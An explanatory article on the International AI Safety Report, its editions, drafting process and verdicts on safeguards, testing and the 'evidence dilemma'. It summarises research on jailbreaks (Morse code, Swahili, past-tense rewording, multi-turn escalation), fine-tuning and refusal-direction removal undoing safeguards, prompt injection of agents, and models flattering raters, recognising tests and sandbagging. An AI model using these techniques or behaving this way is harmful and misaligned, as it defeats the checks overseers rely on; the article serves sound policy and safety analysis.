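# What the International AI Safety Report says about the maturity of AI safety science

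## The Report, its editions and how it is written

The International AI Safety Report is a government-backed review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and which methods exist for managing those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, has chaired it from the start. Each full edition assesses safeguards (technical measures meant to stop an AI system from causing harm) and the tests developers use to find out whether a system is dangerous. Few other documents backed by so many governments assess how mature AI safety science is.

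### The mandate

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the summit's second day, records that the countries represented there, including the United States and China, agreed to support an international review of "frontier AI", the most capable models of the day. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio and promised him a secretariat. Under the statement's terms, which still apply, the writers would summarise the best existing research and point out where more was needed, but would produce no new material and recommend no policies.

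The secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and was called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025. Staff at Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec to which Bengio belongs, share the work. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries choose a long-term international home for it. The 2026 edition still lists staff from both institutes.

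### Five publications in two years

| Edition | Published | Size | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | 75 experts | AI Seoul Summit |
| 2025 Report | 29 January 2025 | 96 experts | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 18 writers | Capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 13 writers | Technical safeguards and risk management |
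| 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 experts | AI Impact Summit, India |

The Interim Report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was a first attempt, and Bengio asked in its foreword for criticism and missing evidence. The first full edition, the 2025 Report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed eight months later. It added a discussion of open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, and began to list evidence gaps for policymakers.

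By the autumn of 2025, publishing only once a year had become a problem. In his foreword to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report: First Key Update*, Bengio conceded that AI can change significantly within months and sometimes weeks. The Report's leaders made the same case in an article for Transformer, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Their example was the "reasoning model", which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. Such models were a novelty with uncertain implications in January 2025, but by October millions of people used them daily. Key Updates are shorter than the annual report and cover only critical developments, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report: Second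 Key Update*, came six weeks after the first, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). It is the only publication in the series devoted entirely to safeguards and risk management.

The 2026 Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had a larger staff and has a narrower scope. It covers only "emerging risks", the ones that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio explains in the foreword that careful analysis is worth more at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and that the Report should complement the work of the scientific panel on AI that the United Nations now has. The release notice, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), presented the findings as material for the summit in India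 later that month. Because the scope changed, the overall verdicts in the 2025 and 2026 editions do not cover quite the same set of methods. For instance, the 2025 chapter on safeguards has a section on technical methods for privacy, and the 2026 chapter has none.

### From first draft to final wording

Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. His team for the 2026 Report had more than 30 people, including two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and three chapter leads. Its members come from universities, think tanks and research groups such as Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. None of them appears in the list of contributors as an employee of a company that builds leading models.

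The writers first send early drafts of their sections to outside specialists in each subject, then assemble a consolidated draft for a wider group of reviewers. These include the senior advisers and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by some 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, both known for their warnings about advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, known for his scepticism about such warnings. Companies and civil society organisations also comment. For 2026 the companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the firms whose safeguards the Report assesses see the assessment in draft, though they have no power to change it. The writers consider every reviewer's comments and incorporate them "where appropriate", as Bengio and colleagues put it.

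The Panel has a more formal role than the other reviewers. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the Panel's rules, which date from February 2024 and applied to the Interim Report and the 2025 Report. Under these rules, Bengio chairs the Panel, which meets at least twice for each edition, and the secretariat collates its comments. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus, and Bengio decides if that fails. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. For the Key Updates and the 2026 Report, the Panel gave only technical feedback. The United States had a nominee on the two earlier Panels but is not on the 2026 list.

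Governments can therefore nominate and object, but they hold no veto and have not signed the Report. Every edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that support it, any individual contributor or even Bengio, who has "ultimate responsibility" for it. The Report's judgements on safeguards are best read as wording that independent writers chose and then defended against several sets of reviewers. They carry less weight than a joint declaration by 30 states, but much more than the opinion of one research group.

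### The rules behind each verdict

The writers have full discretion over the content. Bengio wrote in the forewords to both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report that the UK government's agreement to this had been important to him. In return, the writers may not make policy recommendations. They may conclude that a safeguard often fails, but they do not say whether a company should be allowed to sell a model that depends on it.

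The Report can cite sources that have not been peer reviewed. The 2024 rules give the pace of the field as the reason and call instead for "high-quality sources" with their limitations stated. The writers draw heavily on preprints and on documents that AI companies publish about their own models. In the reference list of the 2026 Report, an asterisk marks any work that a for-profit AI company published or that has more than half its authors at such a company. For example, the entry on content filters cites an asterisked Anthropic paper about the company's own filters. Such evidence may be sound, and often nobody outside the company has the access to produce anything better. Still, part of what the Report can establish about the safeguards on leading models comes from the companies that sell those models.

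Work on the text of the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI released early test results for a model named o3, which did significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. It was too late to rewrite the chapters, so Bengio added a note at the front. He wrote that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach, and he asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. The 2026 Report, the newest full edition as of December 2026, uses evidence from before December 2025, so its material is at least a year old.

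### Where a model can be made safer

To follow what the writers conclude about a safeguard, it helps to know at what point in a model's life it acts. Bengio and colleagues divide development into six stages:

1. Developers collect and clean the training data, an immense number of examples from across the internet.
2. In pre-training they run the model through these examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge.
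3. In post-training they refine its behaviour, with further examples and with rewards for good outputs.
4. They combine the model with other software into a usable system. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components.
5. They deploy the system, inside the company or to the public.
6. They monitor it in use and update it.

Developers can first reduce risk when they choose the training data. A model trained on virology papers may be better at helping with dangerous biology, so a developer can leave such papers out. This is difficult because the datasets are too large for people to read through, automatic filters make mistakes, and whether a text is harmful often depends on who uses it and for what.

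Training offers a second opportunity. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. This works well enough to have become the main method, but people make errors, and a model can learn to flatter them instead of helping them. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model with inputs designed to make it misbehave, then train it to resist them. Developers need an example of an attack before they can train against it, so they are usually behind the people who invent new attacks.

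Testing comes next, although in practice developers alternate between testing and post-training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, a group of people or an automated system attacks the model as an adversary would, adapting the attacks to that model. Developers use the results of both to decide what to repair and whether to release the model, but neither method makes a model safer by itself.

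Once the system is in use, filters can screen requests and answers, monitors can look for signs of misuse, and important actions can require a person's approval. Outside the system, watermarks in AI-generated text or images help investigators trace where the material came from. Each of these measures can fail, so developers combine them in a strategy called defence-in-depth, in which an attack that gets past one layer may still be stopped by another. Open-weight models lose much of this protection because people who run a copy on their own machines can leave out the filters and monitors.

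### Making a model safe and showing that it is safe

Apart from testing, all of this is meant to make harm less likely. Showing that harm is unlikely *enough* is a separate task, and developers can make progress on the first without making progress on the second. For example, training a model to refuse requests for help with crimes can raise its refusal rate and make it safer, but researchers cited in the 2026 Report got around this sort of training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. A test that used only present-tense requests could have missed this weakness. In another study the Report describes, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed much the same.

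The most convincing way to show safety would be a quantitative guarantee, a supported numerical bound on how often a system will fail in a given way. If a model handles 3,000 test requests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.1% (the rough rule is three divided by the number of tests). At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week when the 2026 Report came out. If each made one request a week, a 0.1% failure rate would still mean 700,000 weekly failures. The calculation also holds only if the test requests are a random sample of what users will ask and the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. Attackers break the first condition because they search for rare inputs that cause failures, and models that can tell when they are being tested may break the second.

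In older safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet numerical thresholds of reliability. AI developers have started to borrow a different tool from these industries, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case can combine many kinds of evidence, but it has the weaknesses of each. For example, Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, because bugs frequently escape detection, especially when the team has little access to the model or few resources. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, might one day supply evidence that does not depend on guessing the right test questions, though its methods still rely on major simplifying assumptions.

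Even with good evidence, someone must decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Developers mostly make that decision themselves, and the 2026 Report found no established mechanism for checking it before a model is released.

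## The first verdicts, May 2024 and January 2025: useful methods, no guarantees

The Interim Report of May 2024 described many ways to make general-purpose AI safer, but none that could show it was safe. According to its executive summary, "no currently known method provides strong assurances or guarantees against harm", and its chapter on methods called existing techniques "insufficient to prove that systems are safe". The January 2025 Report reached the same conclusion with more evidence. Both editions describe the models of their day, such as GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, so their technical findings are now out of date.

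### What the writers concluded in May 2024

Some researchers had asked developers to rule out every overtly harmful behaviour in every situation. The International AI Safety Report pointed out that developers could not yet rule out even one particular harmful behaviour in foreseeable situations. A company could foresee, for example, that people would try to trick its chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, but it had no method that could guarantee the chatbot would never do so. As Bengio put it, computer scientists could not give guarantees of the form "System X will not do Y".

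The International AI Safety Report still considered the methods worth using. Developers could train a model to resist known attacks, or limit a system to one narrow purpose so that fewer things could go wrong. Since no single method gave even a partial guarantee, it considered defence-in-depth the practical strategy.

The International AI Safety Report compared AI with nuclear power, where some regulators require operators to calculate the chance of a serious accident and keep it under a fixed limit. One such limit is a one-in-a-million chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant. According to Bengio, who chaired the report, the advantage is that a publicly accountable body decides how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders can see its decision. Nobody had a reliable way to calculate such a figure for general-purpose AI, and the report questioned whether harms such as bias and misinformation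 could be quantified at all. It added that even a shaky estimate can be useful because it forces people to state their assumptions.

### What the 2025 Report kept, sharpened and dropped

A key finding of the 2025 Report is that risk management techniques are "nascent, but progress is possible". In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues wrote that several technical approaches help, but that the best of them often have "highly significant limitations" and lack the numerical risk estimates and guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. In the third chapter, they added that no practical technique could provide even an approximate guarantee.

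The Interim Report made the comparison with other industries deep in its text. The 2025 report moved it into the headline judgement, which made the verdict sound harsher, although the substance had hardly changed.

Some researchers hope to build AI that is "safe by design", with a mathematical argument that it will avoid certain outcomes. The May 2024 report stated that useful guarantees of this kind were "not possible" with current models and methods. The January 2025 report was milder, stating only that nobody had yet demonstrated one, and it described the idea at greater length. Such a system would have three parts: a specification of unacceptable outcomes, a "world model" that predicts what an action will cause, and a verifier that checks each proposed action against both. The guarantee could hold even in situations that nobody had tested, but only if the world model was right about them.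 The 2025 report acknowledged many open questions about doing this for large systems.

The optimism in "progress is possible" had some basis. Researchers had become somewhat better at explaining why a model produced a given output, and more of them were studying whether AI tests measure what they are supposed to. The American and British AI safety institutes had jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published a technical report on the results. The 2025 Report also includes a long table of practices that AI developers might borrow from other industries, though Bengio and colleagues noted that most efforts to manage AI risk were not yet validated, standardised or widely used.

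The 2025 chapter on methods omits two passages from the Interim Report, one on building AI that stays uncertain about its own goals, so that it asks people before it acts, and another on how adversarial training can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. The conclusion changed too. In 2024 it invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify action before there is proof, as a reason to seek agreement and fund research. The 2025 conclusion still calls for both but no longer mentions the principle. The report doesn't explain the change, but dropping the principle fits the rule against recommending policies, since the principle is a view about when governments should act.

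### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, people or other AI models write attacks, and developers pair each successful attack with the response the model should have given. Developers of the major systems all relied on this method, and Bengio and colleagues accepted that it made models more robust, "though only to a limited extent".

The main difficulty is the number of possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can receive about 10^47 different ten-fragment prompts. Developers can train against only a tiny share of them, and the training often failed to carry over to the rest. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The 2025 Report lists several that had worked on requests for bomb-making instructions. Users could write the request in Morse code, hide it in a programming exercise or ask in Swahili, which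 is scarce in training data. They could also start with innocent questions about the history of explosives and work towards the instructions over several turns.

By January 2025 the leading systems resisted most of these tricks, but people kept finding new ones. Users got around o1's safety training within days of its release, and within three weeks researchers had publicised a reliable method for doing so.

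Evidence also suggested that safety training hides harmful abilities without removing them. Researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 (training it further) on just ten examples of harmful text could undo its safeguards. "Machine unlearning" aims to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, but the knowledge often came back. Tests can therefore miss a harmful ability that a little more training would restore.

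Bengio and colleagues judged that attackers had the advantage and needed only moderate effort to get harmful behaviour out of a model. They saw quick repairs as a possible way forward. In one study, a system given a single example of a new type of attack then blocked more than 95% of attacks of that type. Someone has to notice the first attack, so this approach limits harm rather than preventing it. They also said it was unclear how much real harm jailbreaks were causing outside research.

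### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. The Interim Report already covered the risk of flattery. The 2025 Report added that, on especially difficult questions, training a model to win people's approval made its mistakes harder for people to spot without making its answers more accurate. If this holds generally, the method weakens the human judgment it depends on.

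People can also give feedback on very few answers compared with the trillions of pieces of data used in pre-training, so that feedback may not remove everything harmful a model has learned from the internet. Even correct feedback may not be enough, because a model can behave well in situations covered in training and badly in others. For example, some researchers found that chatbots were more likely to act harmfully in languages with little training data.

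One proposed remedy is to have AI help people judge AI, which researchers call scalable oversight. In one version, a model argues both sides of a question and a person decides which side is right. Researchers hope that judging a debate is easier than answering the question. Bengio and colleagues found modest progress. Debate helped people reach the right answers, and early results suggested that it could also improve training, but that benefit had appeared only on a simple reading comprehension task. Results in other areas, such as mathematics, were mixed, and nobody had yet used these methods to train a general-purpose system. Scalable oversight matters most for future models that know more than the people rating them. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues had called it unclear whether humans could oversee such models at all.

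### Interpretability

By January 2025, interpretability researchers had found patterns in models' internal computations that correspond to particular people and places, errors in code, and descriptions of how to make drugs. A developer could in principle use such patterns to detect dangerous reasoning before it appears in the output, or change them to alter the model's behaviour.

Interpretability research had made real progress since May 2024, when the most thorough studies had covered only very small networks performing very simple tasks. But researchers had no known correct answers against which to check an interpretation, and the literature already contained several "interpretability illusions", in which a technique gave a convincing but misleading account of how a model worked. The International AI Safety Report also noted that different techniques for explaining a model's actions often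 disagreed with one another. Language models' own explanations of their decisions tended to be misleading too. Attempts to edit a model's behaviour by changing its internals usually worked only for narrow behaviours and had side effects.

Interpretability also helped attackers. One study found that language models have a simple internal representation of refusing harmful requests, so anyone with access to a model's parameters could easily switch refusal off. The writers thought further progress might favour defenders of closed models, whose parameters attackers cannot see.

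They doubted, though, that interpretability would ever provide a guarantee. A network spreads each piece of information over many of its parts, and each part helps represent many different things. Bengio and colleagues said that knowledge of AI models was more like biologists' knowledge of brains and cells than engineers' knowledge of aeroplanes and power plants.

### Spot checks

Developers mostly assessed risk by giving a model a set of inputs and looking at what it did. The Report calls such tests "spot checks" because they cover only the situations someone thought to include. They were useful for finding problems, and both editions recommend them as a first step. But Bengio and colleagues gave several reasons why the tests could overstate or understate a model's abilities.

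A benchmark is usually a stand-in for the ability people care about, so a high score doesn't always mean a model has that ability. A language model can pass the bar exam and still be unable to write an effective legal brief. Small changes to the wording of a question can change the score a lot. If the questions were in the training data, the score may reflect memorized answers instead of reasoning. Most tests were also in English and reflected Western culture, even for systems used worldwide.

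Red-teaming shows whether a model can produce a harmful output, but the Interim Report points out that it does not show how often this would happen in real use or how much harm would follow. The results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make.

Some companies also gave outside testers only a few days with a new model. To find out whether a model has dangerous knowledge, testers need a version without the training that makes it refuse, and companies did not always provide one.

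The 2025 Report describes two more layers of assessment that could fill some of the gaps. Field tests examine a system under realistic conditions. They include "uplift" studies, which compare how well people perform a harmful task with and without AI. The Report suggests that developers could run these studies in stages, as drug companies do with clinical trials. Long-term assessments track effects on society, though it is hard to tell which effects are due to AI. Researchers had not established how valid or reliable any of the layers was, or how to combine their results into one judgement about risk.

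The International AI Safety Report called this problem the "evaluation gap": a model can pass its tests before release and still be unsafe in use. This worried the writers because companies and governments had started to make promises that depended on the tests. Some developers had promised stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, but a test that missed the ability would not trigger those safeguards.

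### Monitoring in use and hardware mechanisms

Once a system is in use, filters and monitors can check its internal states as well as its inputs and outputs. Bengio and colleagues thought many of these measures were simple and effective in typical use, with few technical barriers to wide adoption. Their main reservation was that moderately skilled users could often get around them. Researchers also had not thoroughly measured how well monitoring worked in practice.

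Human approval is a strong check when a single bad action could do great damage. But it is too slow and expensive for a chat application with millions of users, and people who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much. A developer can also limit what a system can access, for example by running it in an isolated computing environment away from the user's files. This does not help when the system's job is to act in the outside world.

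Tools that identify AI-generated material had a similar record. Watermarks allow near-perfect detection if nobody tampers with them, but simple edits can remove them. In one study, warning labels doubled the rate at which people detected deepfakes, from 10.7% to 21.6%, but people still missed nearly four out of five.

Hardware mechanisms, a new topic in 2025, would build monitoring into the chips that train and run AI models. A chip could report where and when someone used it, how much computing power they used and perhaps what kind of model they ran, without revealing the model itself. A government could then check whether a company, or another country, was keeping to an agreement. Some of the necessary technology already existed in chips such as Nvidia's H100. But nobody had shown that it worked at scale for this purpose, and a well-funded attacker might break it and steal sensitive information.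 A perfect version could show that a company had trained a model of a certain size, but the company would still need other methods to find out whether the model was safe.

### Why the problems were hard to fix

Some of the reasons were technical. The same general-purpose model may give medical advice, look for flaws in software and produce pictures, so testers cannot check everything it will do. Developers also build a model through a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs match the data, rather than designing it part by part. They have little idea what most of those numbers do, so when something goes wrong, they often cannot find the cause.

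AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, added to the difficulty. An agent might operate a web browser or run code, for example, and people have fewer chances to notice its mistakes. Attackers can also hijack an agent by placing instructions where it will read them, such as on a web page. Agents were still unreliable at long tasks, but they were improving quickly. On SWE-bench, a test of finding and fixing faults in real software, the best score had risen from 2% in October 2023 to 26% by the time of the Interim Report and 42% by the end of 2024. Bengio and colleagues cited researchers who argued that testing might never be enough to assure the safety of advanced agents that could plan far ahead and tell a test from the real world.

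Other reasons involved companies and governments. AI companies knew far more about their systems than anyone else and shared little of that knowledge, especially before release. They cited commercial and safety reasons. Some researchers replied that a secure environment could give outsiders full access to a model without exposing many more trade secrets, but outsiders generally had no such access.

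Competition made matters worse. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while answering one query cost a few cents. When a product is expensive to create and cheap to distribute, the leading company can take most of the market, so every company has a reason to save time on safety. Early commercial airlines sometimes skimped on safety for similar reasons. The International AI Safety Report acknowledged that its evidence was thin, consisting of economic theory and cases from other industries, with no direct studies of how much AI companies invest in safety. It also noted that companies have a reason to prioritize safety, since a harmful product can ruin their reputation.

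Governments also faced competitive pressure, and they had to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long, a choice the 2025 Report calls the "evidence dilemma". More openness and less competition would have led to better use of existing methods, but would not by themselves have produced a method that could guarantee safety.

### What a quantitative guarantee would take

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that an AI system fails in some specified way less than once in a million uses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For 95% confidence, the tester must run enough trials that a system with a failure rate of one in a million would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives n = (ln 20)/p, or about 3/p, so the system must complete about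 three million trials without a failure. If it fails once, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

Aviation has a much stricter target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, showing that an aircraft meets this target by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years in the air for a single aircraft. Engineers avoid the need for such long tests because they know what each part of an aircraft does. They measure how often the parts fail and calculate how often failures will coincide. If each of two hydraulic systems fails in one hour out of 100,000, and nothing can disable both together, then both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. AI developers could not make this kind of calculation because they could not divide a model into parts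 with known functions and failure rates, so they had to rely on testing the whole system.

A computer could easily run three million trials. They would cost roughly $100,000 at the few cents per query that Bengio and colleagues gave for GPT-4, but it is difficult to make them count as useful evidence.

Tests must reflect real use to show how safe a system will be for the public. If a system handles a laboratory's English questions safely, that is evidence only about questions of that kind. To draw conclusions about public use, the tester must know what people will ask, in which languages and for what purposes, and people keep finding new uses for these systems. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues concluded that nobody could reliably quantify real-world risk from test results without strong assumptions about use, which are hard to justify.

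The trials also have to be independent. A tester who rewords each of 1,000 questions 3,000 times has three million prompts. But if the model handles all versions of a question in much the same way, the evidence is closer to that from 1,000 trials. Zero failures would then support an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate, which is 3,000 times the limit the regulator asked for.

Someone must also recognise the failures. People disagree about whether an answer is toxic or biased, and nobody can read three million answers carefully, so testers increasingly use AI models as graders. If the grader misses half the failures, the true limit is twice the calculated one.

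Deliberate misuse is even harder to capture in a failure rate. If one prompt in a billion works as a jailbreak, a random sample of three million prompts has only a 0.3% chance of including it, so the system would almost certainly pass. But once somebody posts that prompt online, anyone can use it repeatedly. Passing a test became even weaker evidence of safety in 2025, as models grew more likely to recognise tests and change their outputs, according to PR Newswire.

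### The o3 results and the Chair's note

OpenAI shared its o3 results after the evidence cut-off for the 2025 Report. They showed that these methods would have to control more capable systems than earlier evidence had suggested. Bengio's note includes a chart of scores on four difficult tests: FrontierMath for advanced mathematics, ARC-AGI for abstract reasoning, a 2024 competition for elite mathematics students, and SWE-bench. o3 outperformed many human experts on some of them, and its abstract reasoning result was the one Bengio had thought out of reach.

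Bengio and colleagues had left open whether progress in the coming months and years would be slow or extremely rapid. In the note, Bengio wrote that the new results were evidence that the pace "may remain high or even accelerate". Much of o3's improvement seemed to come from "inference scaling", which means letting a model use more computing power on each problem. This suggested that developers could get past some earlier limits even without larger training runs. Inference scaling usually makes a model more expensive to use, but R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, showed that researchers were bringing the cost down. Bengio added that developers were increasingly using AI in their own work, which might also affect the speed of progress.

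Earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of risks such as cyber and biological attacks, so Bengio thought o3 could have serious implications for those risks. He thought its abilities might also help protect people against misuse and malfunctions. He could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks, because OpenAI had not yet released the model and there was no public information about how it performed on open-ended tasks in the real world.

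Marks in the list of key findings direct readers to the note. They appear beside the findings on capabilities and the evidence dilemma, but not beside the finding that risk management is nascent. OpenAI's results gave no new evidence about how well any safeguard worked, but they meant that developers would soon apply the same safeguards to more capable models. Bengio called for research on the safety implications as an urgent priority for the "coming weeks and months".

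## Acting early or waiting for proof: the "evidence dilemma"

Governments that took the January 2025 verdict seriously faced a choice that Bengio and colleagues called the "evidence dilemma". Developers could not show that their models were safe, nor could anyone show that the most serious of the feared harms would ever happen. A government could act on limited evidence and perhaps waste its effort, or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. A year later, Bengio and colleagues said the 2026 Report aimed to help policymakers through this dilemma.

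### The argument of the 2025 Report

The argument begins with how suddenly new AI capabilities, and the risks that depend on them, can arrive. Bengio and colleagues gave the example of academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A head teacher who scrapped take-home essays at the start of 2022, before ChatGPT, would have had no evidence to justify the decision. But still waiting for a careful study at the end of 2023 would have meant a year of marking essays without knowing who wrote them.

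Evidence, by contrast, comes slowly. In January 2025 there were many reports of people using AI to make harmful fake content, but no reliable statistics on how often this happened. Much of the research on biological and chemical weapons was classified. While evidence is incomplete, decision-makers cannot be sure whether a risk will emerge, or even whether it already has.

If a government acts early, its measures may not work or may prove unnecessary. If it waits, society may be unprepared for the risk, or it may be too late to do anything. For example, nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

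Bengio and colleagues worded each of these steps cautiously, with "might" and "could". That makes the argument hard to dispute, but a government can't use it to judge which mistake is more likely or would do more harm. The cheating example is good evidence that a risk can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that late action fails, since schools could go back to handwritten exams.

Waiting for proof is fairly safe if AI capabilities improve gradually, because warning signs should usually appear before serious harm does. If capabilities improve in leaps, however, the first clear sign may be the harm itself. The 2025 Report notes that its experts disagreed about which to expect.

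### A harsher view of early action in 2026

In the 2025 Report, the worst result of acting early was a useless measure. The 2026 Report, by Bengio and colleagues, warned that early action could entrench ineffective measures or even do harm. It also described the danger of waiting a little more mildly, saying that delay could leave society "vulnerable" but omitting the earlier warning that mitigation might become impossible. These small changes make early regulation look somewhat less attractive.

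An entrenched measure is worse than a useless one because a government cannot easily drop it when circumstances change. For example, some governments impose extra duties on a developer if training a model takes more than a set amount of computation. Training computation is easy to measure, and a developer knows the figure long before the model can do any damage. But Bengio and colleagues had called it an unreliable proxy for risk even before developers turned to inference scaling, which improves a model's results without more training. A threshold that counts only training may now miss some of the models it was meant to catch, and legislators may need years to replace it.

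The 2026 Report also explains more fully where the dilemma comes from. Bengio and colleagues attributed it to gaps in scientific understanding and to companies knowing things about their models that governments do not. Competition between companies and slow institutions add to the problem and would remain even if the evidence were good, so on this account research alone cannot resolve the dilemma for governments.

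### Collingridge's version

David Collingridge of the University of Aston described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. Once the effects are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

General-purpose AI fits this description well. By early 2026, companies in health care, finance and education had built products on a small number of models. Fixing a fault in one of those models can disrupt everything that depends on that model.

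The evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's dilemma in two ways. First, Collingridge expected knowledge to arrive as a technology spread, but wide use of AI has not settled some of the most important questions, partly because companies keep much of the relevant information to themselves. A government that waits may therefore lose its chance to act without learning much. Second, Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched, while Bengio and colleagues worried about rules becoming entrenched. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct applies to both technologies and rules.

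### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI risk is real. If it is, it will cause 100 units of harm unless someone acts. A safety measure costs 5 units and prevents 60% of the harm.

If the government acts now, it loses 5 units whatever happens. It also has a 10% chance of suffering the remaining 40 units of harm, which adds 4 on average. Its expected loss is therefore 9, compared with 10 if it never acts.

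If the government waits and the risk is not real, it loses nothing. If the risk is real, there is a chance *q* that the harm comes before clear evidence does, in which case the government loses the full 100. Otherwise it sees the evidence in time and loses 45, made up of 5 for the measure and 40 from the harm. The expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × [100*q* + 45(1 − *q*)], or 4.5 + 5.5*q*.

Waiting is the better choice as long as this is less than 9, which is true until *q* reaches about 0.82. So even if the risk is serious, a government could reasonably wait unless it thought the harm would very probably arrive before the evidence. If the measure costs only 2, waiting is better only until *q* reaches about 0.31.

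In general, if the risk has probability *p*, the harm is *H*, and the measure costs *c* and prevents a share *e* of the harm, the switch comes at *q* = *c*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(*eH* − *c*)], provided that *eH* is greater than *c*. A result above 1 means that waiting is always better. Small changes in the assumptions can move the switch a long way:

| Assumption | Expected loss from acting now | Expected loss from waiting | Acting is better when *q* is above |
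|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 4.5 + 5.5*q* | 0.82 |
| The measure costs 2 | 6 | 4.2 + 5.8*q* | 0.31 |
| The risk has a probability of 20% | 13 | 9 + 11*q* | 0.36 |
| A late measure prevents only 30% of the harm | 9 | 7.5 + 2.5*q* | 0.60 |
| The measure prevents only 40% of the harm, early or late | 11 | 6.5 + 3.5*q* | Never |

The calculation leaves out a great deal. It assumes that evidence arrives all at once and is never wrong, whereas real evidence is partial and includes false alarms. It compares average losses, so it gives no extra weight to a disaster from which a society could not recover. It gives an early measure a fixed cost and ignores the possibility that the measure could become entrenched, do harm or delay useful products. It also ignores what the government could learn from trying the measure, which is often how people find out whether one works. Finally, it adds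 up everyone's losses as if one person bore them all. In practice a company would pay for much of the measure, while most of the harm might fall on people who never used its product.

The example's biggest omission is that nobody knows the numbers. In January 2025, some experts thought risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control were decades away, while others thought AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years. Two people who agreed on everything else in the example could still reach opposite conclusions if one put the probability at 10% and the other at 20%.

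### Why immature safety science hurts both choices

A government that wants to act early will struggle to estimate how much harm a measure would prevent. The measure in the example costs 5, so it has to prevent more than half the harm to be better than doing nothing. AI developers usually cannot calculate that share, and Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence of how well risk management practices work in the real world. If a government cannot tell whether a measure would prevent 60% of the harm or 40%, it does not know whether the measure would reduce the expected loss or add to it.

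A government that waits needs a warning before the harm occurs. Weak tests make such a warning less likely, which raises *q*. In experiments, some models have performed below their ability on evaluations, which is called sandbagging. Leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they sell, so outsiders may be studying outdated risks.

A clean result is also less informative when the test is weak. Suppose again that a risk has a 10% chance of being real, and that a test finds nothing. If the test never raises a false alarm and would catch a real danger 95% of the time, the probability drops to about 0.6%. If it would catch the danger only half the time, the probability drops only to about 5%. The weaker test's result is a poor reason to relax, and a government can wait a long time without getting better evidence.

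### Does a demand for evidence favour delay?

One objection is that the dilemma makes waiting look more neutral than it is. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argued that insisting on strong evidence before regulation can make that evidence harder to get. Stephen Casper, the first author, also helped write the 2025 and 2026 Reports.

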